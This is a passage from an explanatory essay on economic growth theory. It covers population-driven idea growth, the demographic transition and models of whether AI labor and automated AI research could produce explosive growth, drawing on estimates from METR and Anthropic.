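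Fernald and Jones's accounting cannot test whether research caused the growth in technology, because they chose the ratio of 0.38 so that growth in researchers would explain all of it. The accounting also starts in 1950, so it does not explain the similar growth of the preceding eighty years. Long-run growth was not perfectly steady either. Output per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007, though part of the difference comes from changes in how statisticians measured output.

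If the accounting is right, US growth should slow. Fernald (2016), in *Reassessing Longer-Run U.S. Growth*, expected output per person to grow by well under 1% a year in the longer run. The slowdown could take decades to arrive, because other countries are adding researchers. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25% more than the United States. China and India have more than a third of the world's people, and Fernald and Jones think the two countries had contributed very little to the technological frontier in the preceding fifty years.

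### When did the loop break?

The date of the break depends on which countries we count. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875, so about 1880 is a reasonable date for rich countries. *Fertility and Growth* (Galor 2012) also dates the demographic transition from the end of the nineteenth century. World population growth did not peak until the 1960s.

The link had begun to weaken before either date. Galor and Weil report that population growth accounted for two-thirds of the growth in western Europe's total output between 1500 and 1820. That share fell to 40% between 1820 and 1870, and to 20% between 1929 and 1990.

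The later date fits the failure of von Foerster's curve, which described world population. The earlier date is better for technology, because most frontier research took place in rich countries. Population growth in China or India in the 1950s added few researchers at the time.

### Did the transition stop the acceleration?

The timing supports the claim that falling birth rates broke the loop. US growth per person has risen only slightly since about 1880. A slight rise is consistent with Kremer's model, in which earlier population growth can keep speeding up technology for some time after births begin to fall. World output has also fallen further and further behind Roodman's fitted path since 1960. But part of that shortfall would exist even if the flow of ideas had not changed, because slower population growth itself reduces total output growth.

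A better test is to suppose that people had gone on having as many children as they could support, and that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown by 3% a year, the limit in the earlier example. With Fernald and Jones's ratio of 0.38, technology would have grown by about 1.15% a year. If the research share had also risen as it did, the rate would have been about 2.4%, compared with the actual 1.61%. Growth would have been faster, but its rate would still have leveled off.

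Under these numbers, falling birth rates were not the only obstacle to endless acceleration. People can reproduce only so fast, and ideas are hard enough to find that even the maximum rate of population growth produces only moderate growth in technology. Technological growth would be much faster under Kremer's illustrative values, φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. The ratio is then 2, so population growth of 3% a year would support technological growth of 6%. The transition clearly ended the acceleration of population, but how much it reduced technological growth depends on φ.

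### Other explanations for steady growth

Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1995) offers an explanation that does not need a growing population. A larger economy supports more kinds of products, and each kind needs its own research. If the number of researchers doubles from 100 to 200 while the number of products doubles from ten to twenty, each product still has ten researchers and improves no faster than before. More people then bring more variety without raising the growth rate, and a constant population can have steady growth.

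Young's argument requires the number of products to rise in step with the number of researchers. It also implies that a constant team should keep improving a given product at a constant rate, but Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell for computer chips and most crops. Even if Young is right about growth rates, population may still affect the level of income. In *Growth*, Jones (1998) reviews models of this kind and finds that population size generally changes either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income.

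Kremer suggests that φ could still be 1 if something else explains why measured growth has not accelerated since the Second World War. Technology may have been measured badly enough to hide an acceleration, or growth might now depend less on new ideas than on inputs that people cannot share. But the number of researchers has grown so much that, if φ were 1, the growth rate should have risen many times over. Either explanation would have to account for a very large gap, which makes both harder to believe.

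Roodman objects that steady growth is almost impossible once output affects every input, and this objection applies to most theories of steady growth. In that case, his equations allow steady growth only when the exponents satisfy an exact equality. Steady growth is much easier to obtain if some input grows at a constant rate that output does not affect. Population could be that input after the transition, but US population growth has slowed too much to explain steady income growth by itself. In Fernald and Jones's account, the research share and schooling happened to rise fast enough to make up the difference, though the theory did not require them to.

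Roodman therefore leaves open whether the steady period is a temporary break from acceleration or the start of a long slowdown. His argument gives good reason not to assume growth will stay at 2%, but no reason to expect it to rise rather than fall. The accounting suggests a fall in an economy that relies on human researchers, because the sources that kept growth high eventually run out.

### A shrinking population

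In the 115 richest countries, the transition has now taken the average below two children per couple, to 1.5, according to Geruso and Spears. Japan's population has been shrinking for more than a decade, Europe's since 2021 and China's since 2022. Kuruc, citing United Nations projections from 2022, considers it almost certain that the world's population will begin to shrink later this century.

Jones (2022) concludes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that income would still rise without limit if the population stayed constant, but would approach a ceiling if the population shrank at a constant rate forever.

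The ceiling exists because the total amount of future research is finite. If population falls by 1% a year, the total number of years people live from now on will equal the total for one century at today's population. With λ at 1, people will also make the same discoveries as in that century. The table applies Jones's equations to an economy in which income starts at 1 and initially grows by 1% a year.

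| Years from now | Population remaining | Income, φ = −2, constant population | Income, φ = −2, shrinking population | Income, φ = 1, constant population | Income, φ = 1, shrinking population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 37% | 1.59 | 1.43 | 2.72 | 1.88 |
| 200 | 14% | 1.91 | 1.53 | 7.39 | 2.37 |
| Forever | 0% | no limit | 1.59 | no limit | 2.72 |

With φ at −2, close to the modern US estimates, it makes little difference for the first fifty years whether the population shrinks or stays constant. Most of the early slowdown comes from the population no longer growing. Over several centuries, the difference becomes much larger.

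Jones leaves land out of these equations. In Kremer's production formula, a smaller population has more land per person, which raises income. If population fell by 1% a year and land's share were one-third, income per person would rise by about a third of a percent a year from this effect, without limit. Jones doubts this, and asks whether a single Robinson Crusoe with the whole earth to herself would really be extremely rich. Land can hardly replace people to that extent, so the formula is unreliable for a nearly empty planet. It may still be a fair guide to the first few decades of decline, when additional land per person could offset part of the slowdown in ideas.

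The bigger uncertainty is whether births will stay low for centuries. Jones mentions that groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, could eventually make up enough of the population to reverse the decline. But Geruso and Spears say that no program to encourage births has yet led to a lasting rise in birth rates above replacement, the level that keeps a population constant. Jones also finds, in a version of the model in which people choose how many children to have, that even the best possible policy can fail to restore lasting growth if it comes too late.

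### Would more people make each person better off?

Kuruc objects that faster discovery need not make anyone's life better. In the earlier example, populations of 5 billion and 10 billion both live 100 billion person-years before making a discovery. The benefit depends on how many people live afterwards, and that number depends on what ends human history.

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in 15 years. The population of 5 billion will live 75 billion person-years before then, too few to make the discovery. The population of 10 billion will make it after 10 years and live another 50 billion person-years with its benefits. The first 75 billion person-years are the same in both cases, so the larger population is better off on average only because more people live late in history, when technology is better.

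If new technology eventually kills everyone, a larger population also reaches that technology sooner. If λ is 1, the same total number of people live either way, and faster invention brings no gain on average. If λ is below 1, a larger population speeds up births more than ideas, so the nth person born has worse technology than in a smaller population.

Kuruc reads Jones's result the same way. In Jones's model, low birth rates slowly drive humanity to extinction, so the loss is the richer lives that are never lived. Someone alive today has a more immediate interest in population size, because a larger population would make more discoveries before she dies. This is compatible with Kuruc's result, because he compares moments of life by their order in history rather than following one person through time.

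## The argument that AI labor would restore the loop

The demographic transition left rich economies able to turn output into more machines but not more workers. AI labor might change this, because an economy could spend part of its output on making more AI labor. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, developed this argument at length. He asked whether AI could cause explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

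### Davidson's argument

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, imagines that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, at a lower cost. He calls the scenario extreme and uses it to make the logic clear. The argument has five steps.

1. Until about 1880, higher output led to more people, so labor was an accumulable input, like machines and technology. This is a claim about history.
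2. Because ideas are nonrival, doubling all the accumulable inputs more than doubled output, and growth sped up. Growth theory explains why this could happen, but only history can show that it did.
3. After 1880, higher output made people richer without making them more numerous, and growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up. This is also history, though it takes theory to say that the first change caused the second.
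4. An economy with AI robots can use its output to build more robots, so labor becomes accumulable again. This follows from the scenario and needs no history.
5. Growth should therefore speed up again. This can rest on the historical precedent or on growth theory alone.

Davidson first defends the conclusion by pointing out that growth accelerated the last time labor was accumulable, so he thinks we should expect the same by default. This precedent depends on the first three steps, for which the evidence is mixed. English births responded to wages, and growth leveled off after the transition, but the population figures before 1700 are too poor to show whether growth was already speeding up.

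He acknowledges much of this. He says most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth rise. He counts Kremer's five isolated regions as evidence for the loop, and the difficulty Roodman's model has with the speed of the Industrial Revolution as evidence for a jump. He concludes that the loop probably played an important role but does not explain everything.

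Davidson also considers whether growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find rather than because birth rates fell. He takes several growth models to suggest that growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if rising output had kept increasing the population. That result requires the population to grow faster and faster, which human biology does not allow. This limit weakens the historical comparison more than the case for AI, because it does not apply to AI labor.

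### The case without the history

Models that economists built to explain growth since 1900 can also lead to this conclusion. In these models, adding capital without adding workers has diminishing returns. Davidson gives the example of making more and more laptops and handing them out around the world. At first they make people more productive, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. If AI could do the work of both the laptop and its user, additional computers would remain useful.

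This second route treats AI as a kind of capital that can replace labor. It does not depend on Kremer's theory being right about ancient population growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give some weight to rival institutional accounts of the Industrial Revolution. They think these accounts should lower our confidence that more labor alone would cause explosive growth, but they still find the basic argument persuasive.

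The historical precedent, if sound, is evidence that a real economy accelerates when its labor can accumulate. Without it, the case depends on equations that economists fitted to an economy growing by 2 or 3% a year, and nobody has tested them at growth rates anywhere near 30%.

### The condition for acceleration

The equations are close to Kremer's. Let R stand for everything the economy can build with its own output, which includes machines, computers and the AI labor that runs on them. R has an exponent of γ (gamma) in production, and a fixed factor such as land has the remaining 1 − γ. With the fixed factor set to 1, as in Kremer's model, output is

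Y = A · R^γ

Suppose the economy invests a constant fraction s of its output in R, and that R wears out slowly enough to ignore. The growth rate of R, which we can call z, is then

z = sY/R = sA / R^(1−γ)

So z rises whenever technology grows more than 1 − γ times as fast as R. Suppose also that a constant share of R does all the research. The growth rate of technology, x, is then

x = g · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

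This rate rises whenever λz is larger than (1 − φ)x. For both growth rates to keep rising, x must be larger than (1 − γ)z, and λz must be larger than (1 − φ)x. Together, these require

λ > (1−φ)(1−γ)

This is Kremer's condition with γ in place of α, and investment plays the role that births played in his model. Erdil and Besiroglu use different symbols to derive the same condition for an economy that pays for research out of output.

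The table sets λ at 1 and 1 − φ at 3, close to the modern US estimate. The last column starts with R growing by 10% a year and assumes x and z are already at their long-run ratio.

| γ | (1 − φ)(1 − γ) | What growth does | Years until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | slows down | never |
| 2/3 | 1 | stays constant | never |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | accelerates | 400 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | accelerates | 100 |
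| 0.95 | 0.15 | accelerates | 47 |

The first row describes an economy in which machines do all the research but people are still needed for production. Capital's exponent is about 0.3, and growth slows. With these numbers, automating research alone is not enough. In the last row, AI has replaced people in production too, and land and other fixed factors account for only 5%. The condition then holds unless 1 − φ exceeds 20.

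If γ is 0.95, therefore, the difficulty of finding ideas is not the main uncertainty. Erdil and Besiroglu, using an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, find that γ has to be above 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Roodman's estimate of 4 for 1 − φ raises that threshold to 0.75. The last column also shows that even above the threshold, growth can accelerate slowly. With a γ of 0.7, nobody alive at the start would see much of the acceleration.

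The argument depends mostly on full substitution, the assumption that raises γ from 0.3 to 0.95. AI has to be able to do everything workers do, including physical work and research, at a cost that makes building more of it worthwhile. According to Davidson, many models need a slightly weaker assumption, that enough capital can replace any worker. If some essential tasks still require people, γ may fall as AI labor becomes plentiful, and the table no longer applies.

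### Explosive in which sense?

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, brought these possibilities into mainstream growth economics. They distinguish two kinds of explosion, as do Trammell and Korinek (2020) in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as in Lee's model. In a Type II explosion, also called a singularity, output reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Kremer's model.

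Automating all production of goods can be enough for a Type I explosion. Suppose capital does all the work, so output is A · K, where A is the level of technology and K is the amount of capital. Suppose also that technology improves by 2% a year for reasons outside the model. Capital then grows at the rate sA, where s is the share of output invested. If capital grows by 5% a year today, its growth rate reaches 10% in 35 years and 20% in 70. When AI also does the research, technology improves faster, and the explosion can become Type II.

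Partial automation has weaker effects in Aghion and colleagues' model. If AI takes over a fixed set of tasks and then stops, growth rises only for a time. Growth stays high only if AI keeps automating new tasks. Aghion and colleagues therefore warned that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve", and this warning has shaped most later work.

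Erdil and Besiroglu present a model in which growth can pass 30% a year even without new ideas. Technology never improves, but the economy can build both capital and AI workers. Each AI worker does the work of an average US worker and costs about $15,000 in computing. That figure is based on hardware prices at the time and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If the economy saves a fifth of its income, output grows by about 30% a year.

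That growth is explosive by Davidson's definition, but its rate is constant, so it is not super-exponential. The rate is also sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. If matching the brain took 10^16 operations per second, at the high end of the cited estimates, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the same formula would give growth of about 6% a year. The price of computing hardware was halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace making up the difference would take a little over eight years.

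Erdil and Besiroglu raise a good objection to their own model. When the human population doubles and output doubles with it, each person has as much as before. But AI workers are not consumers, so the extra output would have to go to the people who already exist, and they may not want thirty times as much of what the economy already makes. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the richest people in most countries live far better than the average person with existing technology. That leaves room for a lot of growth, but probably not for decades of growth at 30% a year without new products.

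They think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. Davidson puts the chance that his robot scenario would lead to explosive growth at more than one in three. Both estimates are judgments about how far to trust the models rather than results the models produced.

### Better software on the same computers

AI labor could also grow without any new computers. If a better algorithm halves the computing power that a task needs, the same computers can do twice as much of that task. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a compact derivation of this software-only loop. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, instead of technology in general, and let C be the amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, its labor is C · A, and the research equation becomes

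Ȧ = g · (C·A)^λ · A^φ

With C constant, the right side is proportional to A^(λ+φ). Progress accelerates if

λ + φ > 1

Better software supplies more research labor, and that labor improves the software. This condition has no γ because the loop does not pass through production, so nobody has to sell anything, build a factory or find more land.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months. If λ + φ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after a little over five years. At 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero.

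The outcome therefore depends on φ for software. With λ at 1, progress could not accelerate if φ were about −2, the estimate for the whole US economy, but it easily could if φ were 0.8, the value Bloom and colleagues found for computer chips. Forethought, a research organization where Davidson now works, puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It gives higher chances for two loops that involve hardware, about 65% for AI designing better chips and about 80% for AI helping to produce more of them.

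Progress could surge without accelerating indefinitely. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. In their model, the size of the surge depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly improvements get harder to find, and how close software is to its efficiency limits. A large initial speed-up could produce three years of progress in one even if λ + φ were slightly below 1.

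The software equation counts AI labor by quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, if so, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. This is a serious problem for using the equation to predict discoveries. Ord agrees that the equation describes an explosion of labor rather than of intelligence, but regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

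Fixed computing power may also hold research back directly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that researchers need computers to run experiments and data to train models, so additional AI researchers may have to wait for both. Ord adds that a singularity is impossible unless the time for each round of improvement falls toward zero.

### Several loops at once

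Outside the software-only case, an economy could spend its growing output on more computers and more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this feedback could ease shortages of computing power and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. The model has several research sectors, such as software and chips, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

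In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues present a model in which growth becomes super-exponential if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Checking this condition requires only three kinds of information: labor's share of the economy, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and what share of tasks AI performs in each. If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, 13% is enough for super-exponential growth. At 8%, the long-run growth rate doubles.

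A threshold of 13% is surprisingly low, given that the single-sector model above would need AI to do about 68% of the work in both production and research, even with no fixed factor. A simplified calculation shows where most of the difference comes from. It uses the ratio λ/(1 − φ), the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1%. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates, that ratio is about one-third for the whole economy and 5 for chips. For software, the calculation assumes a ratio of 1, in line with Forethought's even odds.

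If AI does a share *a* of the work everywhere and the amount of AI labor rises by 1%, software eventually improves by *a* × 1% and chips by *a* × 5%. Output rises by about *a* × 1.5%, from the additional labor, better technology and the machines that the extra output pays for. The amount of AI labor depends on spending on chips, which rises with output, on how much computing each dollar buys, and on how efficiently the software uses it. Together, these three gains therefore raise the amount of AI labor by about *a* × 7.5%. The loop accelerates if this increase is larger than the original 1%.

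| What AI labor can improve | Share of work AI must do for growth to accelerate |
|---|---|
| Production and general technology | 68% |
| Also software | 40% |
| Also software and chips | 13% |

Most of the difference thus comes from chips. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in goods production. The low threshold therefore depends on chip research remaining as productive as it was in the past, which is far from certain, however plentiful AI labor becomes.

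### A singularity within six years

In their best-known simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The same simplified calculation suggests why. When AI labor rises by 1%, software adds 1% and the other sectors together add about 0.3%, mostly from chips. Growth accelerates because the total, about 1.3%, is above 1%. If the ratio for software were 0.5 instead of 1, the total would be only about 0.8%, and growth would not accelerate. The result therefore depends heavily on how quickly software improvements get harder to find, and Forethought gives even odds on that question.

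The speed comes instead from the starting growth rate. In the hyperbolic equation, an economy that starts out growing fast reaches infinity early even if B is small. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, so training efficiency has roughly tripled every year, a continuous growth rate of about 110%. With a B of only 0.15, a quantity that starts out growing at that rate reaches infinity in six years, while one that starts at 3%, like the world economy, takes about 220 years.

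Davidson and colleagues calibrated their simulation to recent trends in AI, so some of the speed of progress in it comes from how fast AI was improving before it did any research. Those trends may not be a safe starting point, because companies have doubled the world's stock of AI computing power every seven months since 2022. If software progress depended on that expansion, it could slow when the expansion does.

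Davidson and colleagues call the six-year figure "back-of-the-envelope" and note that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. The simulation also leaves out bottlenecks, because its production formula does not let tasks that only people can do hold back everything else. They consider such bottlenecks important but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

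## Can AI workers produce new ideas as people did?

The equations for the AI loop count an AI worker as one more researcher. But population growth supplied more than extra hours of research. A larger population made more attempts at each problem. Its members differed in knowledge and temperament, and a few had exceptional talent. People also learned by working in many different places, and they bought what others had invented.

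### More attempts

AI labor can easily supply more attempts, because a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers allow. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a researcher, but a new copy starts with all the knowledge the model gained in training. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

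Companies can also replace each AI worker with a better one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. It cites estimates that imply that raising a model's score by one point is worth as much as running about 16 to 35% more copies of it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 121 copies of the older one. The range is wide because the estimates combine two older studies of different tasks. The calculation assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which is doubtful for the hardest problems.

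Someone also has to find out which attempts worked. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Extra attempts therefore help most where checking is quick. A computer can quickly test whether a change makes a program run faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new design for an AI model is better. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with the first kind of problem than with the second.

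### Varied knowledge and exceptional talent

Copies of one model had the same training, so they may all overlook the same things. Suppose each of 100 researchers has a 1% chance of solving a problem. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If they all try the same approach, it stays at 1%, and if they try five different approaches between them, it is about 5%.

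Real copies fall between these extremes because their answers are partly random and users can give them different instructions and sources. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, large groups with only partial contact produced the most complex tools, and it is easier to limit contact between agents than between people. A single model has also learned something about nearly every field, so it might make the connections between fields that Kuznets expected from a large population.

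Human temperament is harder to replace. A stubborn person can pursue an unpopular idea for decades, sometimes without pay, but an AI agent could do so only if someone kept paying for the computing.

There is some evidence on the quality of AI-generated research ideas, but less on their variety. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas received high ratings compared with people's. But high ratings for individual ideas don't rule out that a thousand of them are variations on the same few. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, which found that AI systems attempting research on their own had weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

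In Kuznets's illustration, a population ten times as large includes ten times as many geniuses. Running more copies of an AI model with an ordinary researcher's ability would not add any, because the copies all have the same ability. A company would have to train a model with a genius's ability, and then every copy would have it.

In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This is good evidence of improving judgment, but a system could win most such comparisons without having an idea that changes a field. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the evaluation group METR concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model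 training on its own.

### Learning by doing and physical experiments

Many inventions came from people who were not trying to do research, such as farmers who happened to sow late and found that the seedlings survived the frost. A larger population makes more such accidental discoveries.

AI systems could learn this way too, if companies recorded what happened in each workplace and trained the next model on the records. Every copy of that model would have the lesson at once, whereas a farmer's discovery might take centuries to reach another continent. Cunningham and colleagues include this effect in their economic model, in which a larger economy produces more data, which makes AI more capable. But businesses may refuse to share their records, and a system that works only on a computer will not observe physical conditions such as frost.

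AI research suits AI workers unusually well because most of its experiments are computations. They can write an experiment, run it and often score the result without leaving the computer. In farming or medicine, they have to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover.

Suppose developing a drug takes two years of analysis and eight years of trials. If AI does the analysis ten times as fast, the project takes 8.2 years instead of 10, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Better analysis might also show that half the trials are unnecessary. The project would then take 4.2 years, which is about 2.4 times as fast as the original 10. AI could therefore help a lot in such fields, but mainly by reducing the need for experiments.

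Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own. AI might then solve old puzzles in mathematics and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry while messier fields progressed slowly. This would be a poor substitute for the old loop between population and ideas, because the ideas that fed more people were mostly about farming and other physical work. Narrow progress could still spread to the wider economy, for instance if AI researchers found a way for models to learn from much less data.

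### Who would buy the inventions?

AI systems use electricity and computers but not medicines or clothes. With AI labor, the size of the market therefore depends on who receives the extra income and how they spend it.

Suppose a medicine costs $1 billion to develop, and a million patients can each pay $600 for it. The company would lose $400 million. If the population doubled, there would be two million patients, and sales of $1.2 billion would cover the cost. If AI labor doubled everyone's income instead, and patients were willing to pay twice as much, sales would also reach $1.2 billion. A market can therefore grow without more people, as long as the people who need the product can pay more for it.

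The result changes if all the extra income goes to the richest 1%. Only 10,000 of the patients could then pay more, and each would have to pay an additional $40,000 to cover the loss. Companies would have more reason to develop products that the rich want, but little more to develop this medicine. Taxes and public health insurance could restore the market by giving other patients the means to pay.

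Owners might also spend the income on more computers. That would enlarge the market for better chips and software, the fields that matter most for the AI loop. But somebody must eventually want what the computers produce, or investors will have no reason to keep paying for them.

So far, investors have paid for much of AI research because they expect future customers. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that outside investment covers most of their spending. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Revenue may understate AI's value to users, since a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues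 estimates that chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than companies earn from them. But companies cannot directly finance more research with value that users do not pay for.

### How much research does AI do?

In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, according to the company. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). On more than 90% of the work, including this 26%, Claude did at least large parts under close human direction. It did not work fully autonomously on any part that Anthropic measured.

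Anthropic says the share of its AI R&D work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in six months. It derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, using its own models to rate the work on a scale from the research organization Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, and "leads" means AL4. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The reported rise is large enough that some increase is very likely, but the exact share deserves little confidence.

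The share of work AI does is also different from the share of ideas it contributes. At AL4, a person still decides what to work on, whereas at AL5 a system would identify a problem by itself, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution. If choosing good problems is the scarce part of research, Claude could lead most tasks while contributing few of the important ideas.

Benchmarks show a similar gap between doing research tasks and having new ideas. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Much original work requires reproducing results, but in these tests the original researchers had already chosen the question and the method. On AI research problems with a clear score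 to improve, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. The models still fail most of the time at complex debugging, Cunningham and colleagues report.

The amount of code is another imperfect measure. Anthropic's staff and other contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled, even though coding is only part of the job. He assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that AI does not use more lines to do the same thing. He says some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

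### Is AI research speeding up?

If AI contributes useful ideas as well as more code, AI models should improve faster. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The report concludes that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

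The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. If that share is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

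There are several reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI's general usefulness, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could also reflect a single jump with no other change in pace.

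Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other companies speed up. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to describe the kinds of evidence removed. That freedom makes the report more credible than Anthropic's word alone, but the report is still much less credible than a study that others can repeat. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

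Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures than METR did. In informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers this very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing. Even if people do their own tasks 12 times as fast, they may spend the saved time on less valuable projects or on waiting for computers and one another.

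Most of the speed-up seems to come from people using AI as an assistant, though METR sees signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. AI labor therefore already contributes to improvements in at least one field, but this does not yet test whether AI workers could replace human researchers.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. Their September 2026 estimate, made before METR published its assessment, suggests that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough for this. Cunningham also works at METR, so the two results do not come from entirely separate groups.

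Their model follows an improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

strength = r · e · c

Here r is the return to research, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) from earlier sections. The number e is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and c measures how many ECI points improvements in algorithms add. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of r, e and c is above 1.

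To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so r is 1. They set c to 6.5, based on the relation between models' ECI scores and the computing power used to train them, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With r at 1, the next round is as large as the first only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must increase it by about 15%.

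The actual productivity gain per point is hard to measure. Staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, which Anthropic published with the model, reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. At 9%, the strength of the loop would be about 0.56. An initial doubling of efficiency would then bring a further gain of about 48%, followed by one of about 25%, and the gains would continue to shrink. Including the initial doubling, efficiency would end up almost five times as high as it would otherwise have been.

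If human effort and computing power keep growing at steady rates, even a loop with a strength of 0.56 eventually makes capabilities grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without it. METR's twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with a loop that cannot sustain its own acceleration.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table still assumes that research effort grows threefold a year, but uses other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Its last column assumes that faster staff account for only a third of research effort, which reduces the gain from 9% to about 3% a point. That third is roughly the share of companies' model development costs that went to researchers' pay in one estimate.

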